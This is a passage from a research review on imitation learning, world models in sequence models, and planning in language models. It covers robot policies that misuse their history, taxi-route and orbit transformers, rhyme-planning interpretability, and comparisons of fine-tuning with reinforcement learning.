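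The method requires inputs that separate cleanly into meaningful parts, which camera images don't provide. On Wen and colleagues' version of Hopper, it scored only 145. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe a related method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. It varies the starting conditions to find out which inputs to hide, and needs no expert queries. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input that influences the expert, but they tested it on only two simple control tasks.

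Over-reliance on the car's own motion is still a concern in newer driving systems. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) addresses it by planning once from the scene alone and once with the car's motion included, then combining the two plans. *Not All History Helps* (2026) says that recent planners generally don't check whether their earlier plans are still reliable, and proposes using those plans selectively.

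### Robots that use too little of their past

Many current robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured a similar copying ratio for these policies, using only the previous action. Older policies that predict one best action had ratios above 1, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, even though they received a long history. Random variation in the actions they generate could explain part of this, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a policy ignores its past.

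The proposed remedy trains the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones, so it has to retain information about the past actions. This is nearly the opposite of the adversary's approach. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, this policy succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 15% for a policy without history. A policy that received the history but didn't have to predict past actions almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

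Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit from past-action prediction in *BPP*. Across four other real-robot tasks, average success was 14.4% without history, 12.8% with plain history and 31.8% with past-action prediction. Their own method reached 53.6% by keeping only frames in which a vision-language model detected a relevant event, such as a drawer opening. With plain history, a robot scooping marshmallows sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

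They blame a lack of variety in the training histories rather than a lack of memory. In one simulated task, the robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and they trained its image encoder to output how many buttons the robot had pressed. This made the count more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

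In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) question how general these failures are. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that plain history often works with a suitable network design and enough demonstrations. One design that Torne and colleagues had used failed badly in several of these new tests. In a task where the robot had to move a block to the centre and later return it to its original side, policies with a long history usually remembered the side if they could handle the block at all. Agarwal and colleagues also note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

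### A memory that works as a clock

A history can contain shortcuts other than the previous action. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) tested a policy that had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory held 32 frames spread evenly over the whole attempt, each with a time stamp. The demonstrations ran at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions in 89% of cases.

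Making the robot stand still twice for five seconds changed nothing in the scene, but successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early. All 16 successes were on attempts that required only one repetition. When the robot paused but the pause frames were kept out of its memory, performance returned almost to normal.

They also ran the policy without pauses and altered only the time stamps. Making the stamps advance 1.5 times as fast caused early presses, and halving their speed caused extra repetitions. This is direct evidence that the policy used the stamps to track its progress. Yet a policy trained without time stamps succeeded only 21 times out of 50 when the robot paused, because the pause frames took up space in its memory.

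Adding pauses to the training data did not remove the failure, and it made the policy worse at counting when there were no pauses. Changing the memory worked better. When Zhang and An collapsed every stretch of it in which the scene returned to an earlier state, the policy recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining.

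## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: correct next steps without the underlying rules

The robot that tracked its progress by elapsed time did well until someone made it pause. Models trained on routes or orbits can similarly predict next steps almost perfectly but fail on a related task that depends on the underlying streets or physics. The debate is about world models, which *MetaOthello* (2026) defines as internal representations sufficient to reconstruct the current state of whatever produced the data.

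### Learning Manhattan from directions

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and then directions such as "north" or "southwest", but no map.

The start and end points came from real rides, but the researchers generated the routes. Some were shortest paths, some were shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, as traffic might cause, and the rest were random walks.

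On new pairs of start and end points, 96% to 99% of the models' routes used only real streets, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Choosing the first turn of a shortest path requires lookahead, so teacher forcing didn't prevent this model from planning. The street map is the same in every example, just as the graph was in the experiments where models memorised one large path-star graph.

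### Two measures of coherence

A high share of legal next moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks its position. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore compare longer continuations after different histories. This invented map has six intersections and two-way streets:

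```
A — B — C
|   |
D — E — F
```

A taxi that starts at D reaches B whether it goes north then east or east then north. The same routes are possible from B, so a model should accept the same continuations after both histories. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The compression score is the share of pairs of histories ending at the same place for which the test finds no continuation that the model accepts after one history but not the other.

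The distinction scores use histories that end in different places. From D, "north, east, east" leads to C and "east, east" leads to F. The only legal turn from either place is west, so a one-turn test can't distinguish them. However, "west, south" is possible only from C, and "west, north" only from F. Recall is the share of real differences like these that the model gets right. Precision is the share of the differences the model finds that are real. A model that accepted "west, east" after only one of the histories would have lower precision, because that route is possible from both places.

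The type of training route made a large difference:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

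The usual tests barely distinguish between these models. Almost 100% of the turns they ranked highest were legal, and a simple classifier identified the current intersection from their hidden states at least 91% of the time.

For the last three columns, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with randomly chosen legal ones. Shortest-path sequences average about 40 tokens, so at a replacement rate of 1%, roughly a third of rides should include a detour, and 31% failed. Apparently, one detour was often enough to make a ride fail. After a detour, the route so far is still legal, but it isn't part of a shortest path, so nothing like it appeared in the training data. Behavior cloning has the same problem.

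Random walks include many more histories of this kind, but the random-walk dataset was also larger (4.7 billion tokens, compared with 120 million for shortest paths), and the model trained on it was about 17 times larger.

### A good map with an unreliable position

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map needed flyovers and streets that ran in impossible directions. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

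Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. They identified a pattern of activity for each intersection and could read the taxi's position from these patterns with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In 200 cases, they then altered the pattern to represent a different intersection, one move from the destination. The model chose the right move from the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they used the patterns of random intersections. The model therefore uses this information about position to choose its moves.

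Accuracy was a little lower for streets. When the researchers activated an intersection and supplied a turn, the correct next intersection's pattern grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model has a good map, and most illegal turns happen because it loses track of its position on that map. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the right intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the current one. This happens mainly late in a ride that is still far from its destination. Such states made up 5.4% of the states in the map test but only 0.1% of the states in training.

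Their results also raise doubts about the compression score. In all 146 pairs of histories they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had the right intersection at the end of both histories. The errors came during the continuation. When they moved the destination farther away but kept the histories the same, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score can therefore mean that the continuation is hard, even when the model has correctly merged the two histories.

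This reply works only for the random-walk model. In the shortest-path model, the same method read the position reliably for only 12.7% of intersections. That model did internally represent the direction of the destination, so it had learned roughly where to go without an equally good map. Even for random walks, continuously strengthening the correct position raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

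### Orbits without gravity

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new quantity. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions.

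In the simulation, the positions follow from Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers continued training the model to predict forces, starting with 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

They then trained it on forces from thousands of systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. On five samples of test data, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

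This comparison favours the simple method, because the transformer had to infer those quantities from positions. A planet's mass is especially hard to infer, since a light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, which should be enough to determine the masses' contribution. A model they trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better, so the missing masses probably don't explain the whole failure.

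### How the inductive-bias probe works

The inductive-bias probe applies to quantities other than force. It tests whether a model generalises from a few examples in a way that fits a proposed set of states. In one of the study's test cases, a token starts at position 1 and moves along a line of five positions, so "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2.

1. Give every position a random label, 0 or 1.
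2. Label 100 sequences according to their final position, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them.
3. Record the copy's predictions for new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

If the model generalises by position, the copies should nearly always give the two sequences above the same label, whatever that label is. The first score measures this agreement. The second measures whether sequences that end in different positions get different labels often enough. A model that always predicted 1 would get a perfect first score but fail the second. Both scores are 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model. For orbits, the labels are simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities, and the model is compared with a method that receives those values directly.

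On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top-ranked move was always legal. An LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

Despite that last comparison, the study's transfer tests show that learning Othello moves taught the model something useful about the board. When the task was to predict which player had more pieces, earlier training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a model will transfer badly when it has more to learn from.

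The models may instead be tracking which moves are legal next. In the same probe, they were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. This grouping is enough to predict a legal move but not to reconstruct the board. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. They consider it partly helpful, because confusing two such intersections doesn't immediately produce an illegal turn. The grouping also didn't stop the taxi model from learning the individual intersections.

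### Kepler instead of Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result largely to the model's design. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so neighbouring positions were unrelated symbols at the start of training. After training, the best linear readout of the token embeddings explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. A model that lacks accurate distances can hardly compute a force that depends on them.

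Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the correct past positions during training greatly reduced this accumulation, just as feeding random words to the captioning model had slightly improved its captions.

What the model represented then depended on how much of the past it received:

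| Past positions in the input | Variation in force explained | Variation in the shape of the ellipse explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

With a long history, the model can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With only two positions, it can't fit an ellipse as well, so it has to rely more on the force at that moment. The long history also gave more accurate predictions, so fitting ellipses is the better solution for the training objective, even though it doesn't help with forces.

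The experiment shows that next-step training on correct positions can produce a representation of force, but not that the representation would transfer. All the orbits had a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, and they had to choose the short history using what they already knew about the kind of law they were looking for.

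### The Othello board

The best-known evidence that next-token training can produce a world model comes from Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board, and the model learned to predict legal moves.

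Researchers could nevertheless read the state of the board from the model's hidden states. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a linear readout was enough if it classified each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Changing the model's internal board also changed its predicted moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes follow-up work that found a linear board representation even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

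These models were trained by teacher forcing without board labels, so teacher forcing can produce a board representation that the model uses. The inductive-bias results are consistent with this, because a model can use its board representation to choose legal moves but fail to generalise from it when learning a new task from 100 examples. The orbit study also cites work suggesting that the Othello model relies on a collection of separate rules rather than one coherent procedure.

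The training data also matters. The game transcripts in the linear-readout study were random legal moves, not good play. When the taxi researchers applied their own measures to two Othello models, the one trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction and could continue correctly after forced moves. The one trained on championship games did poorly on both measures and failed as soon as it faced forced moves. Games between good players, like taxi routes that follow shortest paths, cover only a small part of what the rules allow.

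### Changing the objective

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it has little need to summarise its position at each step. Next-latent prediction encourages it to do so by training it to predict its own next hidden state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* tested this on the random-walk taxi data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* used the shortest-path data to test Latent Semantic Enhancement, an addition to multi-token prediction. This method anchors each prediction of a later token to that token's embedding and to the hidden state the model reaches after reading the correct tokens in between.

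| Training routes | Objective | Compression | Rate of forced detours | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | Next token | 0.65 | 75% | 85% |
| Random walks | Multi-token | 0.64 | 75% | 95% |
| Random walks | Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 75% | 87% |
| Random walks | Next-latent | 0.71 | 75% | 95% |
| Shortest paths | Next token | 0.11 | 1% | 69% |
| Shortest paths | Eight tokens | 0.11 | 1% | 72% |
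| Shortest paths | Eight tokens with anchoring | 0.14 | 1% | 73% |

On random walks, next-latent prediction gave the best compression score, and its reconstructed map had fewer false streets, most of them short-range errors. But longer training may have helped just as much. The next-token model in this study went through the data six times, compared with once in the original study. Its compression score was 0.65, up from 0.50, and its success rate with detours was 85%, up from 74%.

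A lower compression score also doesn't always mean worse handling of detours. Joint multi-token prediction halved the score, yet it succeeded with detours slightly more often than the next-token model. This supports Beckmann and colleagues' doubts about what the score measures. In their comparison of two smaller networks, next-latent prediction improved the readout of the next intersection from 82% to 95%, but raised success with detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

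On shortest paths, none of the objectives produced anything close to a coherent map. Anchoring slightly improved compression and the handling of detours, but it lowered distinction precision from 0.36 to 0.29. Ordinary multi-token prediction had a similar effect, which makes sense because it encourages the model to treat different histories alike if they lead to the same later token.

Training a model to predict several steps ahead can teach it false connections. Suppose the training data contains only the routes A → C → E and B → D → E. Both C and D lead to E, so training a simple linear model to predict two steps ahead from A also strengthens A → D, a street that doesn't exist. On simulated street networks, predicting four tokens raised the average probability of such an illegal shortcut from 0.002% to 0.013%, and anchoring lowered it to 0.008%.

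When the true state is available, developers can train a model to predict it directly. Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025) did this with Rubik's Cubes in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. The models represented the cube more accurately and gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder positions. But for city streets or gravity, developers would already need the map or the law that the model was supposed to discover.

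### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Teacher forcing probably isn't the main cause of these failures. In the path-star puzzle, the correct earlier nodes let the model avoid learning how to find the goal. In the taxi task, the earlier turns are legitimate information because they determine where the taxi is. All the taxi models in the original study used teacher forcing, but they ranged from models that could barely handle detours to models with a fairly reliable internal map. Beckmann and colleagues also call the training data the most important factor.

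Scoring one token at a time isn't enough to explain the failures either. Vafa and colleagues proved that a model which identifies exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history must have recovered all the rules. But training data made up of shortest paths or championship games leaves out most histories, and a model that makes mistakes only on those can still have a very low training loss.

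Other training objectives should have the same problem on the same data. Predicting eight tokens of a shortest path still gives a model no practice with detours. Scoring the whole orbit at once would still reward an ellipse as much as a force law, because both give the right positions.

Teacher forcing may still contribute through exposure bias. A direct test would train one model on correct shortest paths and another on its own routes, with a program to check that every street exists. None of these taxi studies made that comparison.

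## Stories, poems and other open-ended writing

A story has no single correct next step, but writing one can still require lookahead. An author who wants a plot twist, for example, has to think of it before writing the scenes that prepare for it. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained by teacher forcing on stories alone would not learn to plan ahead in this way.

### The double agent

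Their example has six events:

1. Alex and Bob, who are friends, set out to defeat an evil king.
2. Bob suddenly turns against Alex, but his attack fails.
3. Alex concludes that Bob is evil too and defeats him.
4. In his last words, Bob reveals that he was a double agent with orders to defeat Alex.
5. He obeyed to keep the king's trust and failed on purpose. He then passes on the king's secrets.
6. Alex uses the secrets to defeat the king.

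The author needs event 5 in mind when writing events 1 and 2. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the first four events before predicting the fifth, and can then work out most of the explanation by simple deduction. It therefore learns little from event 5 about how to set up Bob's attack, just as a model trained on path-star graphs learns little about the first node from the later ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a model to invent twists at random and then contrive explanations for them.

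They did not test this, and they say testing it would not be straightforward. Frydenlund rejects the extrapolation, partly because it had no empirical support and partly because small changes to training made the graph puzzle learnable.

The analogy with the puzzle is also loose. On a path-star graph, each node after the first determines the next, whereas many explanations would fit Bob's attack. The early events also provide some training signal. A model that treated Bob as a possible double agent would assign a slightly higher probability to his failed attack in event 2. It is unclear whether ordinary stories contain enough of these hints to teach plotting.

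### Four small creative tasks

The nearest test, in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses artificial tasks inspired partly by jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question, because the punchline is what connects spies with shoes.

Their models receive no question. They learn from examples of a pattern and must then produce new ones:

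| Task | What the model writes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | two items, then a third | the third has a link to each of the others |
| Triangle discovery | three items | every pair has a link |
| Circle construction | edges in scrambled order, such as 60 12, 31 60, 12 31 | the edges form one closed loop |
| Line construction | edges in scrambled order, such as 60 22, 12 31, 31 60 | the edges form one path |

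In the two discovery tasks, the links come from a fixed graph that the model has to memorise from the training examples. The construction tasks have no such graph, and an answer counts as new only if it scrambles the edges in a new way, not if it just changes the node numbers.

The researchers sampled many outputs from each model and calculated

creativity = different outputs that follow the rule and are not in the training data / all outputs

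Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs follow the rule, 500 of those are copies of training examples, and the other 100 include 20 repeats. The score is then 80/1,000, or 0.08.

In sibling discovery, teacher forcing could hurt by allowing a Clever Hans cheat. Once the first two items are in the input, the model can find the third by looking for the item linked to both. It then gets little practice at choosing the linking item first, so it has to learn each ordered pair of siblings as a separate fact. With 10 linking items and 100 siblings for each, that means learning about 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000 links. If this is right, next-token training should need more data but not fail completely, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect its disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows.

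The researchers fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with either the next-token loss alone or a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. Both versions generated text one token at a time. The mixture improved the creativity score on all four tasks, by a factor of nearly five on the discovery tasks, even though they had chosen the learning rate to suit next-token training. The next-token models lost points mainly by repeating training examples.

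Among models of about 90 million parameters, diffusion models scored up to five times as high as those trained on next-token prediction. Teacherless training helped little or not at all, much as it had with small models on the graph puzzle.

Reordering the answer can help with only one of these four tasks, sibling discovery, where the model could write the linking item first, much like reversing the path in the graph puzzle. In the other three, no token is a natural starting point because each has to fit with all the others.

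The evidence from real text is weaker. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles, the larger teacherless models wrote slightly more varied summaries than next-token models of the same quality on one dataset, but not always on another. Summaries also leave much less room for invention than stories do.

### Random prefixes

A language model's output usually varies because a program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried putting the randomness in the input, a method they call seed-conditioning. They placed a meaningless random string before each training example and gave the model new strings at test time.

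Given different random strings, the models produced varied and original answers even when they always took the most probable token. Longer strings worked better. Without any string, Gemma kept producing much the same outputs under ordinary random sampling, so its creativity score was close to zero. The main comparison of training methods therefore used random strings throughout.

The strings increased variety but did not reduce copying from the training data, and the researchers say they don't understand why arbitrary strings help. They suggest that a string may let the model settle on one idea at the start instead of keeping several open and choosing between them token by token. Part of the effect has a simpler explanation, since the strings' advantage for the small transformer on the discovery tasks depended on a default setting that restricted random sampling to the 50 most probable tokens.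 Random strings did not help the diffusion model, and the researchers did not test them on realistic writing.

### Why teacher forcing can teach planning

Planning can make the very next word easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. If the noun is "accountant" with probability 80% and "bookkeeper" with probability 20%, the best prediction is "an" with probability 80%. More generally,

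P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(z | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, z), summing over z

where z is something that comes later, such as a noun, a rhyme or a plot twist. Human authors often had z in mind when they wrote, so a model that can guess z will predict their words better.

The loss on later tokens also trains the computations at earlier positions. A transformer predicts each token partly from hidden states that it computed earlier in the text, and training adjusts the weights that produced those states. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, as

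∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, for all j ≥ i

Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, although all positions share the same weights. The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i. The terms with j > i train the model to store information at position i for use at later positions. For example, working out possible rhymes at the end of one line may make the last word of the next line easier to predict.

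The training signal from later losses is useful only while the later tokens remain hard to predict, and in the graph puzzle they become easy. Later losses also can't reward the model for choosing an early word that makes a good ending possible, because teacher forcing supplies the author's words regardless of what the model would have written. The model can therefore learn to choose such words only by imitating authors who chose them.

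### How much models prepare

Information in a hidden state may help with later tokens by accident, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs. They use "pre-caching" for information that the model stores because later positions need it. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the gradient terms that link the loss at later positions to the computation at earlier ones.

On an artificial task that required pre-caching, in which earlier positions do work for later ones, a normal model reached a loss of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary text, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens reached only 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier text did not require pre-caching. The gap between normal and myopic training grew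 with model size in a family of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap with tiny models trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. Parts of speech and other syntactic features were about as easy to read from the myopic models' hidden states as from those of the normally trained models, so basic grammar did not need pre-caching.

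These gaps measure more than planning. An induction head, the component that can carry out the edge lookup in the graph puzzle, needs one layer to record which token came before each position and another to use that record. Rofin and colleagues point out that myopic training cannot directly optimize a model for this mechanism, so a higher loss may partly reflect worse copying. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they also found that the features most useful for predicting up to five tokens further ahead tended to be the ones that mattered mainly for the next token, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation.

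How much a model prepares for later tokens also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar stored information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained on path-finding stored a good deal about later tokens too, even with the next-token loss.

### Choosing a rhyme early

Researchers at Anthropic reported the best-known evidence of planning in a large language model in March 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke down the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that usually correspond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

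The researchers then changed these features. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing "rabbit" led to the line "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the intended rhyme had also influenced the words before it. In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that this affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

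Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behavior in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They call it planning only if an internal representation both causes the later word and shapes the words leading up to it. On the "a" or "an" task, the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Strengthening the features for the coming noun made the models that had failed more likely to choose "an".

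They found much less planning in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they changed the features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words in between did not make that rhyme any easier to reach. The models mostly chose the rhyming word late, using the sound from the first line only near the end of the second.

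Maar and colleagues are more positive. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and conclude that all of them plan. When they steered Gemma 2 towards rhymes in "-ight", for instance, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete what was left, and every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

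The steering worked consistently at the last word of the first line. Changing the sound stored there would change the rhyme even if the model chose it only on reaching the rhyming word, so the new rhyme alone doesn't show planning. The completion test is better evidence, but the topic could explain some of the result. A first line that ends in "night" makes words about stars and darkness more likely, and those words make "light" a likely ending whether or not the model planned it.

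Jacopin applied an intervention like Anthropic's to four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. It changed the rhyme only when applied next to the rhyming word, not at the line break. Jacopin also replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Small models might still store the sound at the last word of the earlier line and retrieve it when producing the rhyming word, which would fit Hanna and Ameisen's account.

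Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved as models grew, and that the ability to settle on a later word developed before the ability to shape the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that only larger models have information about the rhyme when they reach the line break.

### From a rhyme to a plot

These results are evidence against the idea that teacher forcing leaves a model unable to plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after pretraining, so its result alone is inconclusive, but models that had only been pretrained also scored above chance on Maar and colleagues' completion test.

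The results provide much less evidence about stories. A couplet requires the model to look ahead one line, and its form shows where the rhyme belongs and what it should sound like. A plot twist can depend on several linked facts, with thousands of words between the setup and the explanation. The myopic training experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, which is too short to contain most plots.

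Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn each kind of planning separately, starting with the kinds that are common and reduce the loss most. A twist affects relatively few words in a novel, so models might learn plotting late. They also suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan. If a model fails to predict the "an" in "an accountant", training supplies it anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict.

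A direct test would train the same model on the same stories with and without teacher forcing, then ask readers whether the early scenes prepare for the ending. Researchers could also look for Bob's secret in a model's hidden states while it writes his attack, and alter that information to see whether the scene changes. None of these studies ran either test. The models would have to write without an outline, because an outline puts the resolution in the input before the first scene, which removes most of the need to plan internally.

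## Fine-tuning on worked solutions compared with training on the model's own attempts

After pretraining, a developer can train a language model on solutions that someone else wrote, or let the model write its own and reward the good ones. Only the first method uses teacher forcing, so a difference in results could show how much teacher forcing hurts performance. Researchers have compared the two methods on tasks with checkable answers, but not on stories.

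### Two ways to learn a card game

A player has the cards 2, 3, 4 and K, where K counts as 10, and must use each number once to make 24. One solution is 10 × 3 − 4 − 2.

Supervised fine-tuning uses teacher forcing on a written solution, with the same loss as pretraining. In the solution "10 × 3 − 4 − 2", the hard part is choosing how to start. Once the input reads "10 × 3 − 4 −", 2 is the only number left, so the model can fill it in without doing any arithmetic.

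In on-policy training, the model writes several solutions and a program scores them. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

| The model's attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 = 24 | 1 | +1 |
| 10 + 4 × 3 + 2 = 24 | 1 | +1 |
| 10 × 2 + 4 + 3 = 24 | 0 | −1 |
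| 10 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 24 | 0 | −1 |

Training then makes every token of the first two attempts more likely and every token of the last two less likely. The model wrote the prefixes itself, so there is no exposure bias. But one reward for a whole attempt doesn't identify which token was wrong. And if all four attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Changing the rules

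Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on rewards. They briefly fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, then continued with either more fine-tuning or RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

One task was the card game. J, Q and K all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. Under the new rule, the old solution to the example gives 13 × 3 − 4 − 2 = 33, while 13 + 4 × 2 + 3 gives 24. In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" or "slightly right". Two further tests kept the rules but changed the images. The results, in percent, were:

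| Task | Change in the test | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | values of J, Q and K | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images | values of J, Q and K | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | type of direction | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | type of direction | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images | red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
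| Navigation from images | other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The scores for the new type of direction are for single steps, and the others are success rates. Fine-tuning lowered every score and reinforcement learning raised them all, though the model still failed about 85% of the time on the card game with new values.

Some of that gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. With up to ten checks per problem, reinforcement learning added 6.0 points on the text version of the card game, but with only one check it added 0.5.

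Reinforcement learning also needed the initial fine-tuning. Without it, the model generated long, rambling answers, and the program couldn't extract anything from them to reward. But after too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules.

### Prompts, training length and the amount of data

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame much of the failure on prompts that never change. They fine-tuned models on answers alone, then gave them a prompt with a new rule but scored the answers by the old one. On the card game, a Llama model scored 68% on this test, close to its 71% under the training rule, so it had evidently ignored the new rule. The statement of the rule was the same in every training example, so it didn't help predict the answers. This shortcut is in how the model reads the question, so it doesn't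 depend on seeing correct earlier answer tokens.

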